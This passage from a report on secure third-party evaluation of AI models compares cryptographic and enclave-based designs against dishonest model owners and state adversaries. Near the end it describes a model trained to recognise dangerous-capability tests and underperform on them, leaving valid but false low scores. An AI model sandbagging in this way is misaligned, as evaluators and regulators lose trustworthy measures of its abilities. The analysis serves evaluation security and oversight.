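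A zero-knowledge proof protects against a forged score much better than an enclave does, because controlling the machines doesn't help the model's owner prove a false answer. A proof and random sampling both let the owner see the test, so the evaluator needs new questions each time. Sampling is weaker than a proof because it can miss a few altered replies.

Homomorphic encryption and ordinary MPC hide the questions but let the model's owner tamper with the result. MPC that resists malicious parties prevents this tampering if the owner has committed to its weights, and it would be the best choice against a dishonest owner if it were faster.

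Split execution with single-use masks and a check on the GPU would stop an owner that attacks only with software, if the enclave's CPU is secure. But this CPU would normally be in the owner's building, because the GPU with the weights is there. An owner willing to tamper with a server could therefore attack the CPU just as it could attack a full enclave.

### A state with physical access

De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways to get physical access: data-center insiders, tampering with equipment during delivery, and legal compulsion. A state may be able to use all three. Gloria Z adds that a state may also be able to influence chip makers, so rival states probably shouldn't rely only on companies based in one of them. An enclave that protects against a cloud company's employees may not protect against the government of the country where it is located.

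Split execution has the same problem. MPC and homomorphic encryption do better in one important respect, because each side can keep its own secret in its own country. A state that seizes the owner's servers then gets the weights but not the test, whereas an enclave would hold both on one machine. But no protocol can protect weights that the state can copy from the owner's ordinary servers.

A state that controls one side of an evaluation could also cheat on a large scale, so protocols that assume semi-honest parties are unsuitable between rival states. Zero-knowledge proofs would still guarantee the score, as long as no state controls their setup. Cankaya designed the sealed room for adversaries like these. It would hide both secrets, but it has not been built.

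A state may also find easier targets than the enclave. An intelligence agency that can log in as an evaluator doesn't need to open a server. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of giving outside evaluators access to closed models, including stolen login details and access that continues after a test has finished. The framework draws on 39 experts, and Google supported the project. An enclave that shuts down after one test limits how long stolen access is useful, but it can't identify who is using an approved account.

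### Agents that use tools

No published double-blind evaluation appears to have tested an agent with tools. Such an agent might spend hours searching the web, running programs, reading the results and deciding what to do next.

In Gloria Z's example, a user puts an agent's software in an Amazon enclave, but the software sends its prompts to Claude through an API, so Anthropic can read them even though the enclave works correctly. In an evaluation, the model would be inside the enclave, but a web search by the agent could reveal the task in the same way.

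The evaluator could put the tools in the enclave too. A confidential virtual machine can run an operating system, other programs and copies of websites, so this requires no new cryptography. But both sides would have to review more code, and the agent could not use the live internet without revealing part of the test.

With homomorphic encryption, the evaluator could decrypt each of the agent's commands, run the tool on its own computer and send back the encrypted result. This would keep the test secret, but an agent that wrote 100,000 tokens would take about 630 days at the 544 seconds per token that AR-HE needed for GPT-2 small.

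Zero-knowledge proofs and sampling could treat the tools' outputs as part of the prompt. They would then show that the model had responded correctly to those outputs, but not that the outputs were genuine. The evaluator could run the tools itself to be sure.

### What no design prevents

A secure protocol protects the calculation, but the agreed output may still reveal too much. The accuracy on a 1,000-question test has only 1,001 possible values, so it reveals less than 10 bits of information. The model's full replies contain far more, and an evaluator could use them to train a model with similar abilities. Hurel and colleagues call this capability reconstruction. They also list the risk that someone will find ways around the model's safeguards. An evaluator who finds them will still know them after the enclave has shut down.

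None of the designs prevents a model from underperforming on purpose. The model has to process the questions even when its owner can't see them, so the owner could use public examples to train it to recognize tests of dangerous skills and fail them. The committed weights would then produce the low score, and every report or proof would still be valid. An evaluator might uncover the hidden skill by training the model further or examining its internals. An enclave could allow this if the owner agreed, but it would be much harder under encryption.

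A secure protocol also doesn't fix a bad test. In a double-blind evaluation, the model's owner, who is the party most likely to complain about unfair questions, never sees them. The two sides could let an independent expert review the test, but that person would then know the questions.

Finally, the owner may give customers a different model after the test, and customers can't detect this unless the owner also attests to its everyday replies or proves them on request. Even if the weights match, the owner could change the system built around the model, for example by removing a safety filter. Hurel and colleagues distinguish this system, which also includes the data the model can use and the interface, from the model itself.
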